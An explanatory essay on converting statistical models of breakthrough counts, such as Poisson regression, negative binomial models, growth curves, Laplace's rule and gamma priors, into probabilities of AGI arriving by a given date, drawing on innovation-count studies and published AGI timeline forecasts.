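# Forecasting AI breakthroughs with Poisson regression, logistic growth and Gompertz curves

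## How a growth curve becomes a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasts of its arrival usually give a probability by a certain date, such as a 20% chance by 2035 or a 50% chance by 2050. Some forecasters base this probability on the history of technology. They list past advances, such as basic innovations, notable AI systems or solved problems, count each one as a breakthrough, fit a simple curve to the counts and extend it to the year they care about. The mathematics is old and mostly easy. It is harder to get from a curve about breakthroughs to a conclusion about AGI, because AGI has not happened and so is not in the data.

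A forecaster could poll experts instead of fitting a curve. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked AI experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. But experts have no track record on this question, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two methods that don't rely on a poll: extrapolating from past capabilities, and reasoning from first principles, for instance about the brain's computing power or the supply of training data.

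Curve fitting is extrapolation. It appeals to forecasters because it needs no theory of intelligence, and a critic can change one number and rerun the calculation. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, defends a similarly modest approach with a thought experiment: someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learns each year only how much effort and computing power went into the field and that AGI has not yet arrived. The task is to decide what probability that person should give to AGI by a certain year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, write that trend extrapolation rests on observable data and has a reasonable record in neighbouring fields, such as the growth of computer chips. They also point out that it assumes continuity and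 cannot predict a sudden breakthrough or plateau. This limitation matters for AGI forecasts because AGI might arrive through a sudden breakthrough.

### Events, rates and the Poisson process

Suppose a forecaster's list shows 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4 breakthroughs in five successive years. Each breakthrough is an event, and the five numbers are the yearly counts. The running total, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 10, is the cumulative count. It cannot fall, so the cumulative curve climbs or stays flat even when a field is in decline.

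The arrival rate is the expected number of breakthroughs per year at a given time. Ten events in five years average two per year, but a forecaster who treats the upward trend as real would put the current rate at four or more. The list of events alone is not enough to determine which is right, because the estimate also depends on the model the forecaster fits to it.

The commonest such model is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a rate that may be constant or change with time. Engineers use it for equipment failures: at a constant failure rate λ, as the National Academies explain in a text on the reliability of defence systems, the number of failures in a total testing time T follows a Poisson distribution with expected value λT. When the rate changes, the expected number is the area under the rate curve, which equals the rise in the expected cumulative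 count over the period. Write m for that expected number. The chance of exactly k events is then m^k × exp(−m) / k!, and the chance of none at all is exp(−m). It follows that

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−m).

Crovelli's *Poisson Model for Number of Landslides* tabulates this formula. For a landslide that recurs every ten years on average, the chance of at least one is 9.5% in a single year, 63% in ten years and 92% in twenty-five. The expected number over ten years is one, but more than a third of decades have no landslide because others have two or three.

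That 63% depends on the events being independent as well as on their rate. *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* compares two sources that each average one earthquake a year. One is a Poisson source, and the other has a history of regular single earthquakes. If the second really does produce exactly one every year, the chance of an earthquake next year is 100%.

A probability calculated from a short record can be very uncertain. Southern California had eight earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 200 years, or 0.04 per year, so the expected number in thirty years is 1.2. The formula gives the probability of at least one as 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 70%. Savage (1994), in *Probability of one or more M ≥7 earthquakes in southern California*, estimated 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 90%. The interval is this wide because the rate is estimated from only eight events,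 and Savage calculated it assuming that the Poisson model was correct.

Unlike with earthquakes, only the first arrival of AGI matters. Forecasters therefore use the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 10% each year, the chance that AGI has arrived is 10% after one year, 19% after two (1 − 0.9²) and 27% after three. This is the cumulative probability, which is what people mean by "the chance of AGI by 2040". The arrival rate of breakthroughs is different from the hazard rate of AGI. It can easily be four or forty a year, and most of those breakthroughs will not be AGI.

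### From the curve to the chance of AGI

A forecaster with a fitted curve still has to choose what its height stands for.

The simplest choice is to read the curve's height in year t as the chance that AGI has arrived by then. The curve must then stay between 0 and 1, though it may level off below 1 if the forecaster thinks AGI might never come. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, took this approach in a review of forecasts made up to 2022. It fitted a smooth probability curve to two judgments by Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Values for other years come from the shape of the curve, which gave 24% by 2030. Karnofsky himself had said only "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, and Epoch AI warned that the extrapolation would miss important parts of his view.

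A curve read directly as the probability of AGI by a given year also needs updating as years pass without AGI. If F(t) is the curve, the chance of AGI by year t, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now)). For example, if one person held the median views in Müller and Bostrom's survey, their curve would give 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. Once 2022 has passed without the machine the survey asked about, and if the person has learned nothing else, the chance by 2040 drops from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

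The curve can also represent the expected number of breakthroughs, m, with each breakthrough having the same small chance p of being the decisive one. If the breakthroughs form a Poisson process, so do the decisive ones, with expected number p × m. The chance of AGI is therefore 1 − exp(−pm). With thirty breakthroughs expected by the target year, the chance of AGI is 3% if p is 0.1%, 26% if p is 1%, and 95% if p is 10%. Nobody has measured p, so a careful forecaster would average over several values. The average can be far from the middle case of 26%. For example, equal weight on 0.1% and 10% gives 49%. The forecast that Epoch AI lists as "Phase transitions and AGI" has this structure. It estimates how many doublings of the world economy will pass before the next shift to a much faster mode of growth, and it needs a separate estimate of the chance that AI will cause that shift or soon follow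 from it.

A forecaster can instead suppose that AGI arrives once a required number R of further breakthroughs has occurred. The chance of AGI is then the Poisson probability of R or more events when m are expected. The Median Group's interactive timelines model uses this method. Its premise, quoted in the forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, is that progress in AI "relies on accumulating insights". The user estimates what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If the list holds 100 insights and the user thinks these are half of the total needed, R is 100. According to Epoch AI, the model extends a straight line fitted to discoveries since 1945 and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2050.

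These two ways of using a count behave very differently even when the average amount of remaining work is the same. In both columns of the table, AGI takes thirty more breakthroughs on average.

| Further breakthroughs expected by the target year | Chance of AGI if each has a 1-in-30 chance of being decisive | Chance of AGI if it arrives with the thirtieth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39% | under 0.1% |
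| 30 | 63% | 52% |
| 60 | 86% | over 99.9% |

If every breakthrough has the same chance of producing AGI, past breakthroughs bring it no closer. AGI could instead require a certain number of breakthroughs, in which case it is almost impossible for a long time and then becomes almost certain fairly quickly. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how AI research works, and we can't tell that from a count of past breakthroughs.

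The last option applies when the curve tracks a level of capability and AGI corresponds to a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a deliberately crude example that uses revenue as the measure. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

This gives a date, which uncertainty about the fit turns into a probability. If revenue only tripled each year, the crossing would move to about 2033, and if it doubled, to about 2038. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance to average annual growth of at least 4.1-fold is also giving a 40% chance to a crossing by the end of 2031. In the more usual statistical form, the chance is 50% in the year when the central forecast reaches the threshold. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance is about 16% in a year when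 the forecast is still one standard deviation below it.

The threshold may be more uncertain than the trend. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast compares the computing power available for training with estimates of what a brain, a human lifetime or evolution required. Epoch AI puts those estimates at between 10^24 and 10^52 computing operations. An error in the growth rate of computing power matters rather little compared with a range of 28 orders of magnitude.

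Fitting a curve and converting it to a probability are separate choices, so a good fit does not support the conversion. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of S-shaped curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, with a nearly perfect R² of 0.9996. They concluded that the "singularity", at which AI comprehensively surpasses humans, is unlikely in the foreseeable future, because the current wave of growth in their model peaks around 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040.

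Yet the parameters Jin and colleagues fitted imply about 930 more notable systems between 2023 and 2040, which is more than in the whole previous history of AI. If each system had a one in a thousand chance of being the decisive one, the probability of a breakthrough by 2040 would be about 60%. At one in ten thousand, it would be about 9%. If the decisive advance needs a new theory that no system in the current wave will contain, the probability would be close to zero. Jin and colleagues argue for something like this last view, because they think language models extend existing deep learning and lack fundamental theoretical breakthroughs. Their pessimism rests on that argument, since the curve alone is compatible with all three probabilities.

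### The curves and the data

Most of the curves in these forecasts come from a few old families. Poisson regression fits yearly counts with a rate that can rise over time. It builds on the distribution that Siméon Denis Poisson published in 1837. In 1838, Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling, as a model of population growth. Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary, proposed in 1825 that the human death rate rises exponentially with age. "Gompertz" now refers to both a distribution of waiting times that follows his mortality law and an S-shaped growth curve that levels off more gradually than the logistic.

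A logistic curve can describe a probability, a cumulative count or a test score, so readers have to check which one it describes. If a cumulative count of AI systems has reached half of its fitted ceiling, half of that wave of systems has appeared, but this does not mean that the chance of AGI is 50%.

Forecasters fit these curves to different kinds of data. Some use lists of historical innovations. Theodore Modis, for example, fitted a logistic curve to 28 milestones. Jin and colleagues used notable AI systems and, as a cross-check, the number of AI papers on a preprint server from 2008 to 2023. A paper count may reflect the number of researchers more than the importance of their findings. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they cannot exceed 100%, however capable models become. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the leading models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020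 to over 86% by 2024. To avoid such a ceiling, the evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### What counts as AGI

None of these records defines AGI, so the definition affects the forecast when the curve is converted into a probability. A stricter definition lowers the chance that any one breakthrough produces AGI, or raises the required number of breakthroughs or the threshold, but it does not change the fitted curve.

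Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Davidson's definition covers virtually any cognitive task and requires that the AI cost no more than a human. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, also require human cost or less, for nearly all valuable tasks. They multiply the chances of a series of necessary steps in software, hardware and society, and get 0.4%. They stress that their definition excludes superhuman AGI that is expensive and cheap AGI with uneven abilities, so their figure is compatible with a much higher probability under a looser definition.

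The wording of a forecasting question can matter more than the choice of curve. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap comes from how the question was framed, and part from the difference between a capability that exists in a laboratory and one that employers have put to use. According to the RAND review, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

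## Breakthroughs arriving at a rising rate

A long list of past breakthroughs may show that they are becoming more frequent, even though nobody can predict the year of the next one. Poisson regression treats the number of breakthroughs in each year as random, assumes that the expected number follows a smooth trend, and estimates that trend from the record. Economists have used it on two centuries of innovations, but forecasters have rarely used it for AGI.

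### The model and how to fit it

Write μ(t) for the arrival rate in year t. The simplest model with a trend is

log μ(t) = a + bt,

where log is the natural logarithm. The actual count in year t follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ(t). The constant a fixes the level, since exp(a) is the rate in year 0. The slope b fixes the growth. Each passing year multiplies the rate by exp(b), so b = 0.01 means growth of about 1% a year. The rate doubles every ln 2 / b years, which is 69 years when b is 0.01. When b is zero the rate is constant, and when b is negative breakthroughs are becoming rarer.

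To fit the model, a forecaster looks for the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. If y(t) is the count in year t, the probability of the whole record is the product of the yearly Poisson probabilities. This product is the likelihood, and its logarithm is

ℓ(a, b) = Σ [ y(t) × (a + bt) − exp(a + bt) − log(y(t)!) ],

with the sum running over all the years. The function has a single peak, so a computer finds the best values quickly. At the peak, the fitted rates add up to the actual number of breakthroughs, and the average date of a breakthrough is the same in the model as in the record. For a given period, the fitted trend therefore depends only on how many breakthroughs there were and on their average date. If a historian moves one breakthrough ten years earlier and another ten years later, the fit stays exactly the same.

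The earlier list has 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4 breakthroughs in five successive years, which makes ten in total, with an average date of year 3.9. The best fit has b = 0.50, or growth of 64% a year, and a rate of 4.3 in the fifth year. If the trend holds, a forecaster would expect about 120 breakthroughs in the next five years. But ten events are too few to estimate growth precisely. The standard error of b is about 0.26, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no growth to a doubling every eight months. The expected number for the next five years could be from about 10 to about 1,500.

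### Why counts need their own method

An ordinary linear regression fits a straight line to the same five counts. The line rises by 0.9 breakthroughs a year and gives −0.7 breakthroughs for the year before the list begins, which is impossible.

Ordinary linear regression also assumes that the counts scatter equally widely around the line in every year. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the count varies much less in a year with an expected 0.3 breakthroughs than in a year with an expected 3. Two extra breakthroughs are therefore more surprising in a quiet decade than in a busy one, and Poisson regression takes this into account. A forecaster could try to avoid both problems by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, but this fails for any year with no breakthroughs because zero has no logarithm.

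These problems matter less when the counts are large. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, accept linear regression as a good approximation for counts that vary widely and lie far from zero. Their own series of innovations never exceeds eight a year, so they use Poisson regression. Davis and Wu likewise call the classical models, which assume normally distributed data, inappropriate for time series of counts. Researchers often try both. *Analysis of patent activity in the field of quantum information processing* (2012) applies linear regression, Poisson regression and two other kinds of model to the number of patents filed each year from 1993 to 2011. It leaves out 2012 because that year's data were incomplete. It makes sense to do the same with any list of breakthroughs, since an incomplete final year pulls the fitted trend down.

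Over the next five years, the straight line through the small example predicts 32.5 further breakthroughs, while the Poisson regression predicts about 120. Most of this gap comes from the logarithm in the Poisson model, which keeps the rate positive but also makes it grow exponentially. A Poisson model whose rate rises in a straight line would give a much lower number.

### Two centuries of innovations

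The longest records for this method list basic innovations, those radical enough to open up new industries. They became important in an argument about "long waves", economic cycles of about fifty years that Nikolai Kondratieff described in the 1920s. Joseph Schumpeter tied these waves to innovation. In 1975 Mensch argued that basic innovations cluster in depressions, when firms can no longer profit from what they already make.

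To test whether breakthroughs cluster, a researcher has to know what the record would look like if they arrived at random. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that the right comparison is a Poisson process, whose rate may be constant or changing. Random events bunch together by chance, so a few crowded decades don't prove that breakthroughs cluster. He criticises researchers who divided history into supposed upswings and downswings and compared them using tests for normally distributed data. The dates they chose may just separate busy and quiet spells that arose by chance.

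Sahal's *Generalized Poisson and related models of technical innovation* (1974) used the right family of models a year before Mensch's book. Silverberg says the paper was largely overlooked and used better methods than most later work, although its series were too short to provide much evidence about fifty-year waves.

In *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, Silverberg and Lehnert (1993) found a highly significant exponential rise in the arrival rate of innovations in several series. The rate grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the series, which means it doubled every 69 to 139 years. After they removed the trend, the counts were much less overdispersed, but they still varied more from year to year than a Poisson model predicts.

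Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, modelled the trend and the extra variation in one regression. They merged two earlier lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date where the lists disagreed. Their preferred model extends the basic one with a second-order polynomial trend, log μ(t) = a + bt + ct², which allows growth to speed up or slow down, and replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial one.

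A negative binomial model multiplies the year's expected value μ by a random factor that averages 1, then draws the count from a Poisson distribution with the resulting mean. The factor follows a gamma distribution with variance α, which gives the count a variance of μ + αμ² instead of the Poisson variance of μ. For example, with μ = 3 and α = 0.5, the variance is 7.5 instead of 3, and the chance of a year with no innovations rises from 5% to 16%.

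Such extra variation is common in count data. Lawless (1987) notes this and calls certain negative binomial regressions perhaps the most convenient remedy. *Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship* reports that the patent counts of 128 firms from 1968 to 1974 also varied more than a Poisson model allows.

The second-order negative binomial model fit the innovation data significantly better than pure Poisson models of the same or higher order. Silverberg and Verspagen found no sign that clusters return at regular intervals or that a busy period tends to continue. Of their hypotheses about clustering, the evidence supported only the weakest, that the data are overdispersed. They concluded that earlier researchers who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supports. If Silverberg and Verspagen are right,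 a recent burst of innovations gives a forecaster no reason to expect either another burst or a lull.

### A worked example, with and without cycles

De Groot and Franses used the same merged list and reached a different conclusion. They had 213 yearly counts, from 1764 to 1976, and fitted a trend together with several cycles. Without the cycles, their estimates give

μ(t) = exp(−1.222 + 0.0105t),

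with t in years since 1764. The rate starts at about 0.3 basic innovations a year and reaches about 2.7 in 1976. It grows by a little over 1% a year, so it doubles every 66 years. This is close to the upper figure that Silverberg and Lehnert found.

The slope b is fairly precise for a historical estimate. The trend implies about 230 innovations in total, and a rough calculation from that number gives a standard error of 0.0012. If the Poisson model is right, the doubling time lies between 54 and 85 years with 95% confidence. Overdispersion would widen this range.

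The full model, including the cycles, has a pseudo-R² of only 0.184. Pseudo-R² measures fit for models like this one, where the ordinary R² doesn't work well. A low value is expected with such small counts, because even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly couldn't say whether next year would bring one innovation or five. If the trend were exactly right and everything else were Poisson noise, the trend would still explain only about 30% of the variance in the yearly counts.

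De Groot and Franses report cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They ran 66 regressions, one for each cycle length from 1 to 66 years, each with the trend and a single cycle. They then combined the five best-fitting lengths in one model. With 66 lengths to choose from, some will fit well by chance, and the usual p-values don't account for this. Even without a correction, the evidence for two of the five cycles is weak, with p-values of 0.112 for 13 years and 0.341 for 34 years.

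A crude correction multiplies each p-value by 66, the number of attempts. The 5-year and 24-year cycles, with p-values of 0.0082 and 0.0046, then also lose their significance. The 61-year cycle, with a p-value of 0.0001, remains significant. But its p-value comes from a plain Poisson model, which makes p-values too small when the counts are overdispersed. The model also has no quadratic term, so the 61-year cycle, which repeats only three and a half times in 213 years, may partly reflect a bend in the trend.

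Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Many economic and political series fluctuate on all time scales, with larger swings over longer periods and no characteristic cycle length. In a finite record, the strongest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record. Economists with 100 to 150 years of statistics would keep finding cycles of 50 to 60 years, whether or not the economy has any. This explanation doesn't fit the 61-year cycle exactly, because half of 213 years is about 107. However, de Groot and Franses tried no cycle longer than 66 years, so they could not have found a 107-year one.

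It seems safest to forecast from the trend alone, without adding cycles. The negative tests by Silverberg and Verspagen are better evidence than the findings of cycles, since they allowed for overdispersion and a curved trend. The 61-year cycle has troughs in 1849, 1910 and 1971, which puts the next one in 2032, so a forecaster who believed in it would expect fewer basic innovations in the early 2030s than the trend suggests. De Groot and Franses also found that the link with the economy reversed during the period. Until about 1850, troughs in innovation match troughs in the Kondratieff wave, but from 1883 peaks in innovation match them. They say they have too little evidence to tell which pattern will hold in future.

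### Extending the trend

If the trend continued unchanged after 1976, the rate would be about 4.6 basic innovations a year in 2026, and the expected total from 2027 to 2050 would be 127. Growth after 2026 adds fairly little to that total, since a rate that stayed at its 2026 level would give 111. The growth that the forecaster assumes between 1976 and 2026 matters more, since a rate that stayed at its 1976 level would give only 66.

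A small bend in the trend can change the forecast more than this. For a record of this length with about 230 innovations, the standard error of c, the coefficient of the quadratic term, would be about 0.00002. Curves with c equal to 0, +0.00002 and −0.00002 would therefore fit the past about equally well. The table shows the innovations per year that each curve gives when extended into the future.

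| Year | Growth slows (c = −0.00002) | Steady growth (c = 0) | Growth speeds up (c = +0.00002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| 2100 | 4 | 10 | 25 |

Silverberg and Verspagen's result suggests that the trend bends, so a forecaster can't avoid this uncertainty by leaving out the quadratic term. The quadratic is also unreliable for long-range forecasts, because the rate eventually falls towards zero if c is negative and grows faster than any exponential if c is positive.

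The regression also gives every innovation equal weight. De Groot and Franses concede that this is an important shortcoming, because some innovations change the whole economy and others don't. The number of breakthroughs can rise while progress slows. If each year brought twice as many breakthroughs as the last but each was worth only a quarter as much, the total gain would halve every year.

Silverberg describes a model in which the more radical innovations are, the more they cluster. This fits the observation that patent counts are relatively smooth over time, while counts of radical innovations are extremely jumpy. AGI would be about as radical as an innovation can be, so if the pattern extends that far, a smooth trend in ordinary breakthroughs is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

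The last assumption is that breakthroughs are independent. Schumpeter expected a radical innovation to attract a swarm of imitators and improvers. Silverberg and Verspagen found no such effects among basic innovations, but their list covers the whole economy, where a new drug has little to do with a new engine. The dependence is probably stronger within a single field. Many AI systems share one underlying design, so a single advance can lead to dozens of entries on a list of notable systems.

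### What AGI adds to the problem

Fitting the regression to AGI alone, without the other breakthroughs, would not give a useful forecast, because the yearly counts would all be zero. Every term with y(t) would disappear from the log-likelihood, leaving only −exp(a + bt) for each year, which is largest when the rate is as close to zero as possible. The best fit would therefore be that AGI never happens, however short the record. To get any other answer, the forecaster has to start with a prior for how likely AGI is.

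The forecaster can only forecast breakthroughs in general and then use one of the rules to convert them into a chance of AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant breakthroughs were the basic innovations in the worked example, with 127 expected from 2027 to 2050. The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 under a few rules. The second column uses the Poisson distribution, and the third uses a negative binomial distribution with α = 0.5 and a new random factor every year.

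| Rule | Poisson counts | Negative binomial counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each breakthrough has a 0.1% chance of being decisive | 12% | 12% |
| Each breakthrough has a 1% chance of being decisive | 72% | 71% |
| AGI requires 100 further breakthroughs | over 99% | 90% |
| AGI requires 150 further breakthroughs | 2% | 14% |

Overdispersion hardly matters when every breakthrough has the same small chance of being decisive, because good and bad years largely cancel out. It matters more when AGI requires a fixed number of breakthroughs, because extra variation makes it more likely that the total reaches that number either early or late. If the random factor lasted, with a single value for the whole period from 2027 to 2050, the 72% would fall to about 62%. Silverberg and Verspagen found that clusters do not persist, at least for basic innovations, which is evidence against a lasting factor.

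The percentages vary far more between rows than between columns, so even a much better regression would not settle whether the answer is 12% or 72%. Sarma and colleagues see a similar gap in forecasts that extrapolate benchmark scores, because it is unclear how what these tests measure relates to general intelligence.

A definition of AGI that requires it to do a large share of the economy's work adds a further delay. Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovation had almost no correlation with productivity growth at the same time, and predicted it well only 20 to 30 years later. Software may spread faster than the railways and power stations of earlier waves, but a forecast of breakthroughs does not include the time people take to adopt them.

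### Poisson regression in AGI forecasts

No well-known forecast of AGI seems to use Poisson regression in the strict sense. Epoch AI reviewed five forecasts that rest on an explicit model, and its descriptions of them don't mention the method. *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents* (2022) uses similar mathematics. It fits a Poisson process to the dates of AI patents and extends the cumulative number to 2030. The fitted trend follows the record closely except in the early 1990s, but it predicts the number of patents rather than the arrival of AGI.

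The Median Group's insights model is the AGI forecast most similar to this approach. It counts only discoveries at least as significant as LSTMs, a type of neural network for handling sequences. According to Epoch AI, it gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2100 and does not reach 50% until after 3000. Epoch AI's staff gave it only 3% of the total weight when they averaged five models.

The Median Group draws a straight line through the cumulative count, so it in effect assumes that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate and b is zero. Epoch AI mentions that the rate may instead be falling because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries (negative b), or rising because investment in research is growing (positive b). Poisson regression would estimate b from the list and show how uncertain the estimate is.

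The sign of b can matter a great deal. Suppose AGI requires 100 more insights and researchers currently find two a year. At a constant rate, the expected total reaches 100 after 50 years. If the rate grows by 1% a year, this takes about 41 years, and with 5% growth it takes 25. If the rate falls by 1% a year, it takes 69 years. If it falls by 2% a year or more, the expected total never reaches 100. A list of a few dozen insights would probably not be enough to tell these cases apart.

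Poisson regression can use explanatory variables other than time. This matters because a trend over time may only reflect a growing number of researchers. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) found that historical waiting times were compatible with a constant 1% chance per year that mathematicians prove a given conjecture. But the number of mathematicians had grown roughly exponentially along with the population, and this growth hid the true distribution. A rate estimated from such data would not apply if the number or speed of problem-solvers changed sharply.

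The study of 128 firms related patents to spending on research and development, and a forecaster could similarly relate AI breakthroughs to the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If the arrival rate of AI breakthroughs rose only with the tenth root of computing power, fivefold yearly growth in computing power would still double the rate every 4.3 years, compared with 66 years for basic innovations. If computing power later grew only 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to 17 years.

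The tenth root is an invented figure, and a forecaster would have to estimate the real relationship from the same short lists. Computing power and the number of researchers have also risen together, so their effects would be hard to separate. The Median Group avoids part of this problem by counting only insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes a description of these as advances that improve capacity "without increase in resources expended". The list therefore leaves out whatever AI has gained from larger computers alone, and a forecast based on it will be too late if those gains are enough for AGI.

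## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

AGI has not yet been developed, so a regression on AGI alone gives a rate of zero. Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the forecaster would have believed about the rate before AI research began. Each year without AGI then lowers the estimated rate. Since the only data are failures, the forecast depends mostly on the prior and on how much each failure shifts it.

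### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to a sunrise tomorrow if they know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability p of rising every day, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before any observations.

For AGI, each year is a trial that succeeds if AGI arrives. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(n + 1), and the average chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that next year fails too, given n failures so far. This is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so

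P(AGI next year) = 1/(n + 2).

Simple counting would give the same answer if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the first year. The chance of AGI within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1).

Davidson counts 64 years without AGI from the end of 1956 to the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1.5% chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. He rejects these figures because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, this initial 50% estimate is why the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

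*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of his longer report, compares Laplace's rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. The guess is silly because we know how long buildings usually last. We also know that very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's rule leaves this out.

### Years, months or decades

A second fault of Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. They want to know the chance of another decade without one. Ada treats each decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, or about 67%. Byron uses yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

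Ada and Byron have the same data but different priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a decade without the event a chance of 1/2, while Byron's yearly trials implied a chance of 1/11. These numbers follow from the length of the trial each used, and neither chose them on purpose.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore drop trials and use a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ. They look for a prior that stays the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or in years, and only a density proportional to 1/λ does. If S events have occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is then

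(1 + t/T)^(−S).

When S is zero this equals 1, so the event would never happen, which is also the regression's result. They fix this by adding one virtual success, an event that the forecaster counts without having seen it, which makes the chance of no event T/(T + t). They reach the same formula by shrinking the trials in Laplace's rule towards zero length, and by using a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express.

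The new rule solves the problem of units, but it still gives an optimistic estimate for AGI. Seventy years had passed without AGI by the end of 2026, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 would be 24/94, or 26%. The rule always gives a 50% chance that the event will happen within as much time as has already passed. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and they consider Davidson's approach a good choice when a forecaster has comparable cases.

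The choice of prior matters most when an event has never happened, as with AGI, and less once there are events to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile has an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. Based on the three most recent such earthquakes, their method gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Based on fourteen going back to 1906, their method gives 55.6% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%.

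### A prior that expects a long wait

A more flexible prior lets the forecaster say how long they expected AGI to take. The usual choice is a gamma distribution for the rate λ, with a density proportional to

λ^(A−1) × exp(−Bλ).

Its mean is A/B. The forecaster can think of it as what they would know after seeing A events in B years.

For a given λ, the chance of no event in n years is exp(−λn). Multiplying the prior by this gives λ^(A−1) × exp(−(B + n)λ), which is another gamma distribution with B + n in place of B. So n years of failure simply add n to B. The chance of no event in the next T years is the average of exp(−λT) over this new distribution, which works out as ((B + n)/(B + n + T))^A. Therefore

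P(event within T years) = 1 − ((B + n)/(B + n + T))^A.

With A = 1, B = 300, n = 65 and T = 15, the chance of AGI in the next 15 years is 1 − 365/380, or about 4%. Sixty-five years of failure lower the estimated hazard rate only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365 a year, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

When A is 1, B is also the number of years within which the forecaster originally gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The table keeps A = 1, n = 65 and T = 15 and changes only B.

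| B, in years | Chance of AGI in the next 15 years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 11.5% |
| 0 (the time-invariant rule) | 18.8% |

The parameter A measures how sure the forecaster was of the starting rate, A/B. If that rate stays at 1 in 300, the chance is 1.5% with A = 0.1 and 4.8% with A = 10. A low value of A means the forecaster thought AGI would be either very easy or very hard. Sixty-five years of failure then rule out most of the easy cases, which lowers the chance.

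### Davidson's starting point

Davidson's 2021 report uses a version of this model with separate trials. He calls A the "number of virtual successes" and the starting rate the "first-trial probability". The forecaster also chooses a year from which to count failures and decides what counts as a trial. Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because it draws on comparable historical cases but leaves out the details of AI research.

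He chooses A by asking how much a forecaster should lower the estimate after repeated failures. Suppose the estimated yearly chance starts at 1 in 100 and fifty years pass without success. With A = 0.1, the estimate drops to 1 in 600, which he finds far too large a change. With A = 10, it drops only to 1 in 105, which he finds too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

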